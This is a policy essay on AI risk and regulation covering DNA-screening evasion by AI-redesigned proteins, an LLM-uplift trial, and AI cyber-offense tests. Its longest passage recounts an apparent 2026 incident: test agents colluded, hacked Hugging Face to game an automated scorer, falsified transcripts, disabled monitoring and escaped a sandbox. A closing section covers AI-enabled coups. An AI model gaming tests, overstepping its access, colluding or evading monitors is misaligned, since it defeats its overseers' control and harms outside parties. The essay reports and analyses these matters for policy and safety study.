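Companies that screen can still miss dangerous orders. In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers with orders connected to the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, and 36 shipped the DNA. The researchers had disguised the orders only lightly, according to an account carried by UNMC, an American medical centre. Suppliers have had three years to improve since then, and NIST's planned tests of suppliers and their software should eventually show whether they have.

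AI can also make screening harder. Most screening software looks for similarity to known sequences, but AI design tools can propose a protein with a different sequence that may still behave like the original. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether screening software recognised redesigned versions of hazardous proteins, in a study published in *Science* in October 2025 and summarised in *The Paraphrase Project*. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that they generated more than 75,000 variants on a computer and that the software didn't consistently catch them.

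The team then worked with the companies to update the tools. The updated tools detected an average of 97 per cent of the variants most likely to keep their original function, according to the preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues. Computer metrics determined which variants counted as likely to work, so laboratory tests might give a different rate. The figure also applies only to redesigned versions of proteins that the companies already knew to be dangerous. One of the scientists who commented for the Science Media Centre considered it a larger challenge to predict which newly invented proteins would be harmful.

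The repair shows that defenders can respond to a new capability when friendly researchers discover it first, but it took a while. Two of the researchers had described the weakness in a technical report dated October 2023, two years before *Science* published the results, although the companies installed updates in the meantime.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that a version of the model without safeguards found a way past certain screening systems, but that a malicious person would find the method inconvenient in practice.

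Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, has set targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026). It wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also wants to keep attackers from working out which suppliers are weak. This last aim conflicts somewhat with public accountability, because naming the companies that fail a test would put pressure on them to improve but would also show attackers which suppliers to use.

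Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that current screening can't be the only safeguard, because laboratory methods and AI agents are advancing, and say they would move on to other measures if it became too weak. They are already expanding their programme to cover other services and materials that an attacker might need, and building ways to pass warnings to the police.

### What a language model adds to a novice's chances

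Screening matters less if would-be attackers fail in the laboratory anyway, as Aum Shinrikyo did with anthrax. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much language models help beginners with practical work.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. The five tasks together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease.

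Only four people with language models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could not measure any effect precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut a novice's chances of success by three-quarters or more than doubled them.

The model users did better at some parts of the work. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The model users also tended to get further through the steps of each task. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that using a language model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely,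 with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but the interval includes no benefit, and researchers who choose an analysis after seeing results have more freedom to find a pattern.

The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model users to finish the core tasks. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Still, the low rates in both groups support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that knowledge is only part of the difficulty. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

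A real attacker would face some obstacles that the participants didn't. The laboratory was fully equipped and stocked, so the trial left out obtaining materials, which is the stage that DNA screening guards. The participants also didn't have to join the tasks into one continuous project. But a trained biologist can recognise a model's wrong answers and might get more out of it than a novice. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

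The models have also changed since then. SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that they outscored every human expert on its tests of biological knowledge, although its tests of practical tasks on a computer were less conclusive. GPT-5.6 Sol set new records on three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests. xAI reported a "material improvement" in biological work for Grok 4.6, along with better refusals of dangerous requests. As the section on detection described, Anthropic no longer rules out that its models could meaningfully help a sophisticated user.

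These findings mostly concern what a model knows or can do on a computer. The trial is a good reason not to assume that high scores mean success in a laboratory, since the 2025 models had also done well on biology tests. But it can't show that the 2026 models would help as little. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, helped fund the trial and could pay for a repeat with current models and more participants.

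### The race to repair software

An attacker on a computer network doesn't need to buy anything as distinctive as a dangerous DNA sequence. They need a way in, such as a flaw in the software, a stolen password or an employee they can fool. The barrier therefore has to be at the target, and for software flaws it takes the form of a race:

1. Somebody finds the flaw.
2. The software's maker writes a repair, known as a patch, and tests it.
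3. The maker publishes the patch.
4. Each organisation that uses the software installs it.

An attacker who knows about the flaw can exploit it at any organisation that hasn't reached the last step. Publishing the patch can temporarily increase the danger, because attackers can study it to find the flaw.

The last step, installing the fix, is often the slowest. Microsoft published a patch in March 2017 for the Windows flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited 59 days later. The worm still disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches examined flaws that attackers were already using in devices at the edge of company networks. Organisations fully repaired only about 54 per cent of these flaws during the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

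Kapoor and Narayanan find some reassurance in the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, but they became mainly a tool for defenders, who can examine their own systems more closely than outsiders can. Google has since added language models to its fuzzers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough, with teenagers taking down major websites, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended today.

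The comparison with fuzzers is imperfect because the latest models can also work out whether a crash is exploitable and build the attack. A fuzzer only reports the crash, and a skilled person usually has to do the rest. Few people have that skill, which protected many targets that were slow to install patches. OpenAI classes a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at that level.

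*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a summary of OpenAI's tests by the security company Socket, reports that Astra took 29 hours to turn unknown flaws in a browser into a working attack. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release, which had protections missing from the first version. It also produced a working attack on an operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the makers and is withholding the details while some systems may remain unrepaired.

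Taking over a network requires many more steps than finding one flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can complete the whole sequence on network ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to take over. With the same amount of computing, GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. These results probably overstate the models' chances against a well-defended company, because the range had no staff watching for intruders and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, though a small clinic may also have nobody watching.

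The same ability can help defenders if they get it first. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, let large technology companies and organisations that maintain widely used software search their own code for flaws with Mythos Preview while the public had no access to it. OpenAI has a grant programme for cybersecurity. Kapoor and Narayanan call both efforts important but insufficient. They want similar help for hospitals, schools and power grids, and they want professionals to be paid for reporting flaws beyond those in technology companies' products.

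Such programmes help people find flaws faster and perhaps write patches faster. They do much less for a water company that can't switch off its control system to install a patch. Finding flaws faster may add to the backlog of uninstalled patches, because every discovery produces another one for the same overworked technicians to install.

Legislators can regulate this part of the race without mentioning AI. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product. The Act's remaining duties, including handling flaws throughout a product's support period, apply from December 2027. These rules protect against any intruder, including AI agents that no human sent, such as the OpenAI test agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

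### When outside barriers are enough

How much protection a barrier gives depends on how many attackers can avoid it, how widely suppliers or targets have adopted it, and how often it works. Suppose attackers choose among suppliers at random. Let u be the share of attempts that take a route around the guarded step, c the share of suppliers that have the barrier, and d the chance that it stops a dangerous order where it exists. The share of attempts that gets through is then:

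u + (1 − u)(1 − cd)

| Attempts that avoid the step (u) | Suppliers with the barrier (c) | Detection rate (d) | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 90% | 28% |
| 0% | 80% | 97% | 22% |
| 0% | 100% | 97% | 3% |
| 10% | 100% | 97% | 13% |

The first row corresponds roughly to Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. Better screening software changes little while a fifth of suppliers don't use it. Even perfect screening doesn't stop attackers who can avoid the screened step. A barrier outside the model is therefore sufficient only if attackers can't avoid the step it protects and its coverage is nearly complete.

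Attackers don't choose suppliers at random, and someone who knows which ones don't screen can go straight to one of them. But a refused order can expose the attacker. At the 2030 targets, a person who could try three suppliers without consequences would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one order through (1 − 0.72³). If the first refusal led to an arrest, the chance would stay at 28 per cent. Reporting refused orders to the police could therefore matter as much as improving the software.

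The third condition is that defenders act in time. A new AI capability can suddenly lower the detection rate or expose a flaw in thousands of computers, and attackers can choose that moment to act. Defenders must find the weakness, develop a fix and install it before the capability reaches many people who would abuse it, which may mean before open-weight models gain the same capability.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders can adapt fairly quickly, because a few hundred suppliers can update their software much faster than millions of organisations can. Its coverage will be poor at least until the United States and other countries make it mandatory for every supplier. Attackers also don't always need to buy synthetic DNA, since dangerous pathogens already exist in nature and in laboratories, and the anthrax in the 2001 letters did not come from a DNA supplier.

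Additional barriers at other steps would help. If an attacker had to pass three independent barriers that each stopped 90 per cent of attempts, one attempt in a thousand would succeed. Over a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 10 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for a single barrier that stops 99 per cent of attempts. Even 10 per cent is a high risk to accept for a pathogen that could spread around the world, and the risk would be higher if the barriers shared weaknesses, as they often do. For example, a convincing false identity could get the same person past a DNA supplier, an equipment dealer and a contract laboratory.

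Cyberattacks are hard to block because intruders have many ways in, and protection depends on every hospital and power company fixing its own systems, which is slow. But a single failure usually does limited damage, and people can often undo it. When hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, the electricity companies restored it within hours, largely by sending staff to operate switches by hand. A cyberattack becomes catastrophic only if it disables many essential services at once or keeps one of them down for a long time. Defenders can therefore fail to stop many attacks and still prevent a catastrophe, provided the most important systems have backups that work without the network.

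The main danger to this tolerance is shared software, because one flaw can expose thousands of targets on the same day. WannaCry spread to about 150 countries through a single flaw that already had a patch. If a model could find such flaws in hours, defenders would need a head start, which they would get only if the developer tested the model before release, warned the affected companies and made other customers wait. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that pre-release testing can give defenders useful time. But a law that binds only DNA suppliers, software makers and hospitals can't require an AI developer to do that testing, so the head start would depend on the developer's goodwill.

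## Harm that arises in training, testing and internal use

Screening orders, repairing software and monitoring customers mostly guard against people outside the developer who want to cause harm. But in July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face though nobody had told them to, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. A rule on use could prevent this kind of harm only if training and testing a model count as using it.

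### The argument that rules on use come too late

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubted that legislators could foresee how people would use general-purpose models. They also made an objection that would hold even if legislators could. It concerns deception and misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The argument that Ball and Ramakrishnan made has four steps:

1. A model can acquire dangerous tendencies during training, including a tendency to deceive people.
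2. The tendencies are then part of the model, whatever anyone later uses it for.
3. Users generally can't detect them or do much about them.
4. A rule that binds users therefore comes after the dangerous step, and it binds people who can't fix the problem.

An AI system might even blackmail or defraud its own users, and it makes little sense to hold them responsible for preventing that. Some of the danger may also appear before training ends. Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed to experiments suggesting that a model might deceive its developer to keep its original goals and values. They called this evidence preliminary and accepted that researchers dispute what it implies for behaviour outside the laboratory.

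Perault's hammer is a poor comparison here because, unlike a model, a hammer doesn't acquire tendencies while it is being made. A car with faulty brakes is a closer comparison. The law regulates how people drive, but it holds the manufacturer responsible for the design of the brakes, which few drivers could inspect.

The third step is the weakest, because the developer is also a user and can test its model in ways that no customer can. The second step may also be too strong, since a model's behaviour depends partly on its instructions and the software around it. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence on both points.

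### Why the most capable model runs inside the company first

A developer has to run a model to train it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour received a high score. If the tasks involve writing software, the model takes actions on real computers, usually in a sandbox, which is an isolated environment meant to keep those actions from affecting anything else.

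The developer then tests the model to learn what it can do and which safeguards it needs. For these tests, the developer may switch some safeguards off, because it learns little about the model's ability to attack a real target if the model refuses to attack a practice one. The model is therefore least restrained before its release to customers.

Developers also have reasons to use a new model before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. A model that writes software can speed up work on the next model, and the company can start using it while still preparing the safeguards for the public version. Ball and Ramakrishnan gave the example of a developer using a powerful model to make money on the financial markets, and accepted that a rule on use could cover some of the risks there.

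They were more worried about a misaligned model that a company uses to build its successors or monitor the company's security, because a fault in one system could spread to the others. There is already some evidence of agents interfering with their supervision. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) recounts a claim by California's attorney general that OpenAI reported in October that it had discovered agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

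### The attack on Hugging Face

Two accounts of the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. These three work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, and they spent six days at OpenAI without payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts but could remove non-public information from their report. They did not investigate the earlier events in training, so the account of those events comes from OpenAI.

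On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note on an internal OpenAI service asking other agents for a missing file. Agents that were supposed to work alone began to exchange messages there, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it failed. The security staff repaired it without understanding what the agents had been doing, and OpenAI resumed its tests.

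The test that led to the attack, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can break into software set up for the purpose. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found one another again. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

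Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check they were trying to get past.

Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One agent stopped after reasoning that its instructions covered the test target and not Hugging Face, but it continued when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to keep the others from transferring private data. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack quickly joined in. A written prohibition would probably have made little difference to most of them.

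The damage was limited. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging system. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. The agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

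Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the first break-in, and OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack the next day. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. The attack had faded long before then. Many agents, including the main coordinators, had finished their test runs by the morning of 12 July, a week before the alarm.

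### Training, safeguards and falsified records

OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training then reinforced the cheating, and the company thinks this may have made the model more likely to cheat in the July tests. This supports the first step of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument, although OpenAI has not shown how much of the cheating in those tests came from that run.

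Measures around the model can greatly reduce a dangerous tendency, even one that comes from training. When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Such measures may still leave too much risk. If the rate fell from 1 in 100 tasks to 1 in 10,000, a service that ran a million comparable tasks a day would still produce 100 dangerous ones, though few customers set their agents impossible hacking tasks.

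The tests also suggest that the developer could have detected the problem, even if an ordinary customer could not. OpenAI already used software to monitor its models' written reasoning during much of their training, but not in these evaluations. It later checked the July records and concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring.

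Records are less reliable evidence if the agents can alter them. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. In every case they saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and not the staff, but an inspector who relied on the same records could also have been misled.

### Other breaches during training and tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. According to Mondaq's legal analysis *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left some of the test environments connected.

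Meta also blamed a faulty set-up when one of its models hacked another company during testing, and Google made a similar disclosure, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026).

California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. It also alleges that an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

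| Incident | User | What was off limits | Who noticed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI, testing hacking ability | The internet, other agents and outside systems | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Some private data taken and servers compromised |
| Three organisations, disclosed in July | Anthropic, testing hacking ability | Outside systems | Anthropic, during a later review | Unauthorised access to the organisations' systems |
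| Training run, 20 September (alleged) | OpenAI, training a research model | Systems outside the sandbox | OpenAI, within minutes | The agent used an outside chatbot |

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and nobody is known to have died. In the July attack, the agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI could still switch off the computers they ran on. Several incidents depended on human mistakes, such as leaving a connection open or setting an impossible task. Some experts quoted by Mondaq attributed the Hugging Face attack to human hubris because OpenAI's staff had chosen to reduce the safeguards. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that a well-designed test would fail in the same way, and no evidence that agents would try to escape human control permanently.

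But four leading developers have reported breaches within a few months, so preventing a catastrophe can't depend on perfect test set-ups. A similar mistake with a more capable model could do more damage. One of the three independent investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get", writing in a personal capacity in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

The number of incidents is also uncertain. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had disclosed 27 such incidents when the state filed suit. The larger figure counts losses of control rather than successful attacks, and some may have been trivial.

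### Whether anyone intended the break-in

If an employee of OpenAI had done what the agents did, prosecutors would have had a fairly simple case. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. But Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and thinks Congress may need to act.

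OpenAI's engineers intended the agents to attack practice targets, not Hugging Face. The agents chose to attack Hugging Face, and some described the act as unauthorised, which would be damaging evidence against a human defendant. But an AI agent isn't a legal person, and it is unclear whether a court would treat its reasoning as the company's intention. OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the evaluation (Fortune, 2026), but this is a limited defence because a hacker can break this law without malice.

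Mondaq's analysis suggests that the Act's provision on reckless damage could avoid the problem, since a company that deliberately removes safeguards while leaving a connection to outside networks might be reckless. However, the provision still requires someone to have accessed the computer intentionally, and recklessness is enough only for the resulting damage. A victim who sues for compensation under the Act must also prove a violation, so a civil case could fail for the same reason.

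Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. Under that approach, the bureau would not pursue a developer whose test went wrong. When the *Los Angeles Times* reported his remarks, the FBI had not announced any investigation of the incidents.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, with some hesitation compared a careless developer to a tiger owner who doesn't lock the cage. The owner never wanted the tiger to hurt anyone, but is still responsible. The comparison fits civil liability for careless or dangerous activities better than it fits the crime of hacking.

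### Lawsuits and inquiries

California has changed its civil law to address part of this problem. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, relied on this rule when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

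The rule removes a defence, but the plaintiff must still prove its case. The group accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which forbids accessing a computer, or causing someone else to access one, "knowingly and without permission". The internal observations from late May could help show that OpenAI knew its agents had reached the internet, but not that anyone at the company knew the agents would enter Hugging Face.

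Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the state's own suit on 16 November 2026, and it largely avoids the question of who intended the attack. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety measures and of testing dangerous models without adequate controls. He argues that this violates the state's Unfair Competition Law and is a public nuisance, or conduct that harms or endangers a community. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

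California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count many more violations, for example by counting each misleading statement separately, and California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The court order California seeks could matter more than these payments, because it could require OpenAI to change how it trains and tests models. A lawsuit about harmful conduct would then have imposed development rules on one company.

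The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but declined to comment further (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). Members of a Senate subcommittee sent questions about the breach to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). Senator Josh Hawley also opened an investigation. The Senate can publish what it learns and propose legislation, but it can't convict or fine anyone.

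At the beginning of December 2026, California's suit against OpenAI was about two weeks old. When IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) appeared in November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law. Existing law may eventually provide a remedy for the July attack, but it has taken months to begin testing that in court.

### Treating the developer as a user

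Supporters of use-based regulation can reply that the developer was the user in all of these incidents. OpenAI chose the tasks, started the agents and supplied the computers. The incidents are also consistent with Howard's argument that a model harms nobody until someone connects it to a system that acts in the world, because OpenAI made that connection when it gave the agents tools. On this view, a law on use can cover tests, internal work and some kinds of training.

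It's less clear which uses the law should list. A legislator could easily have listed tests of hacking ability, but OpenAI traced the unauthorised communication to ordinary training runs. To catch the problem at that stage, a law would have to cover every training run in which agents use tools. Regulating use would then lose its main attraction, which was that it left developers free to build models as they liked.

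OpenAI has responded by requiring monitoring of its models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. For models in the class of Sol's successor, Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. The requirement depends on both what a model is doing and what it is able to do, so a law that copied it would be both use-based and model-based.

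Such a rule might well have prevented the July attack, if OpenAI is right that monitoring would have given it more than a day's warning. To prevent an irreversible loss of control, the rule would have to work almost every time. If 80 incidents could each become irreversible, and controls had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one independently of the others, there would still be about a 55 per cent chance that at least one got through. Most of the incidents OpenAI counted were probably far less dangerous, but a company facing incidents that could become irreversible would need to prevent most of them from starting as well as detect them.

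Developers also have to act on the problems they detect. Under OpenAI's rules from August, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If California's account of the September training run is correct, that run continued for much longer, though OpenAI may not have classed the alert as severe. A two-hour delay does no harm when an agent is only asking a chatbot a question, but it could be disastrous if the agent were disabling a hospital's computers or copying itself to machines that OpenAI didn't control.

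The authorities would have even less time, because they would first have to learn that something had happened. A rejected loan applicant may complain about a bank's software, but an internal test has no customers to complain, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered never noticed. A state that regulated internal use would therefore need inspectors inside the company or a legal duty to report incidents. Such duties usually apply to companies because they develop models, whatever they use the models for.

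Conduct-based law can more easily deter the companies that train the most capable models than it can deter terrorists, because these companies are known to the authorities, have a great deal to lose and mostly want to stay in business. After the attack, but before California sued, OpenAI paused some of its training, strengthened its security and delayed its largest planned training run. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, along with concern about the company's reputation and what the models might do next.

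The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only if it recognises the danger in time. OpenAI resumed its tests in July because the people responsible had not understood what the earlier signs meant. Even a large developer could be unable to pay the damages after a catastrophe, and no court order would help once a system was running where nobody could stop it.

### Stolen models and secrets

A model can also endanger people while its developer isn't using it, because a thief can copy the weights of a powerful model in storage. The unpublished training methods that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to protect, which they called algorithmic secrets, are a separate target. A foreign state that learned one could train dangerous models of its own without stealing the developer's weights.

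Theft is already a crime, but a foreign intelligence service has little reason to fear American prosecutors. Even a thief they can prosecute may be caught too late, because neither compensation nor a prison sentence can take back what a competitor has already learned. In March 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing secrets about the company's AI supercomputers, and alleged that he had begun copying files in May 2022.

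Protection has to come from the developer, through secure storage, careful hiring and limits on who can reach the most sensitive files. Supporters of use-based regulation could treat the developer as a supplier at a chokepoint, like a company that sells synthetic DNA. The comparison works fairly well for weights, because they are files kept in known places, where an inspector can check who has access. But the law would still have to specify which models need this protection, so a property of the model would trigger the duty.

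The comparison works less well for secrets, because an employee can take an idea without copying anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out that legislators would struggle to describe in advance which algorithms a company must protect, and that the description might help a foreign adversary. This is one reason they wanted the company supervised as a whole.

An AI agent could also steal a model's weights. In July, OpenAI's agents reached confidential credentials when they gained control of its research cluster. The company then quarantined the main model's weights and began to restrict access to weights more tightly. There is no public evidence that the agents took any weights. If an agent copied a capable model to computers elsewhere, the theft would also be a loss of control, and the developer could no longer end it by switching off its own machines.

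## Uses that the rules permit, exempt or cannot reach

A use rule can fail to stop some dangerous uses even if it is clearly worded, its regulator is well staffed and defendants are easy to find. Legislators deliberately exempt some uses, mostly by armies and intelligence services. Other uses happen abroad, where the law has little force. Harm can also build up from millions of deployments that are each lawful and useful, so no single one gives a regulator a reason to step in.

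### The military exemption

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The preamble justifies this exemption on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a better place for rules on warfare.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. If an army lends its image-analysis system to the police, the police use falls under the Act, and a company that sells one product to both soldiers and hospitals must comply. But a system that only helps an army choose targets is exempt, so an employer that uses AI to rank job applicants will have more duties under the Act than an army that uses it to rank targets. The army must still obey the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon,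 but that law is conduct-based, and courts usually apply it long after people have been killed.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a court opinion to recount a US dispute over a supplier's contractual limits on military uses of AI. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still barred them from putting Claude in charge of lethal weapons or using it for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his staff to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March he formally declared the use of Claude in the Defense Department's systems a supply chain risk.

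Hegseth relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts disagreed about the result. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic under one of the laws and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order still lets the Pentagon stop using Claude and choose another supplier, according to the newsletter Popular AI (2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

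On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Department feared loss of life if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and that the majority found this fear reasonable. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms. The majority did not require hostile intent by Anthropic, but the dissenting judge thought the law required it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could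 in theory send updates.

The Department says it no longer uses Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

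The Department reasonably argues that elected officials, not a company, should decide how the armed forces fight. But a contract that allows any lawful use prohibits only what the law prohibits, and few laws cover these two uses. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. American agencies also buy personal data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant, and a model could combine those records on a scale that no human staff could manage.

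Suppliers may also become more reluctant to set their own limits. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing.

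### How AI could help a small group seize power

Government use of AI could also threaten the political system itself. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that anyone who wanted to seize a state used to need many people who could refuse to help, such as soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders. If AI systems did those jobs, a would-be dictator would need far fewer people.

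Suppose an illegal order succeeds only if twenty officers obey it, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If AI systems that always obey replace fifteen of them, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Real officers watch one another, so refusals tend to spread or not happen at all, but the order is still safer to give when it depends on fewer people.

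Davidson and his co-authors identified three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state fills the army and the civil service with AI systems that obey the leader before the law.
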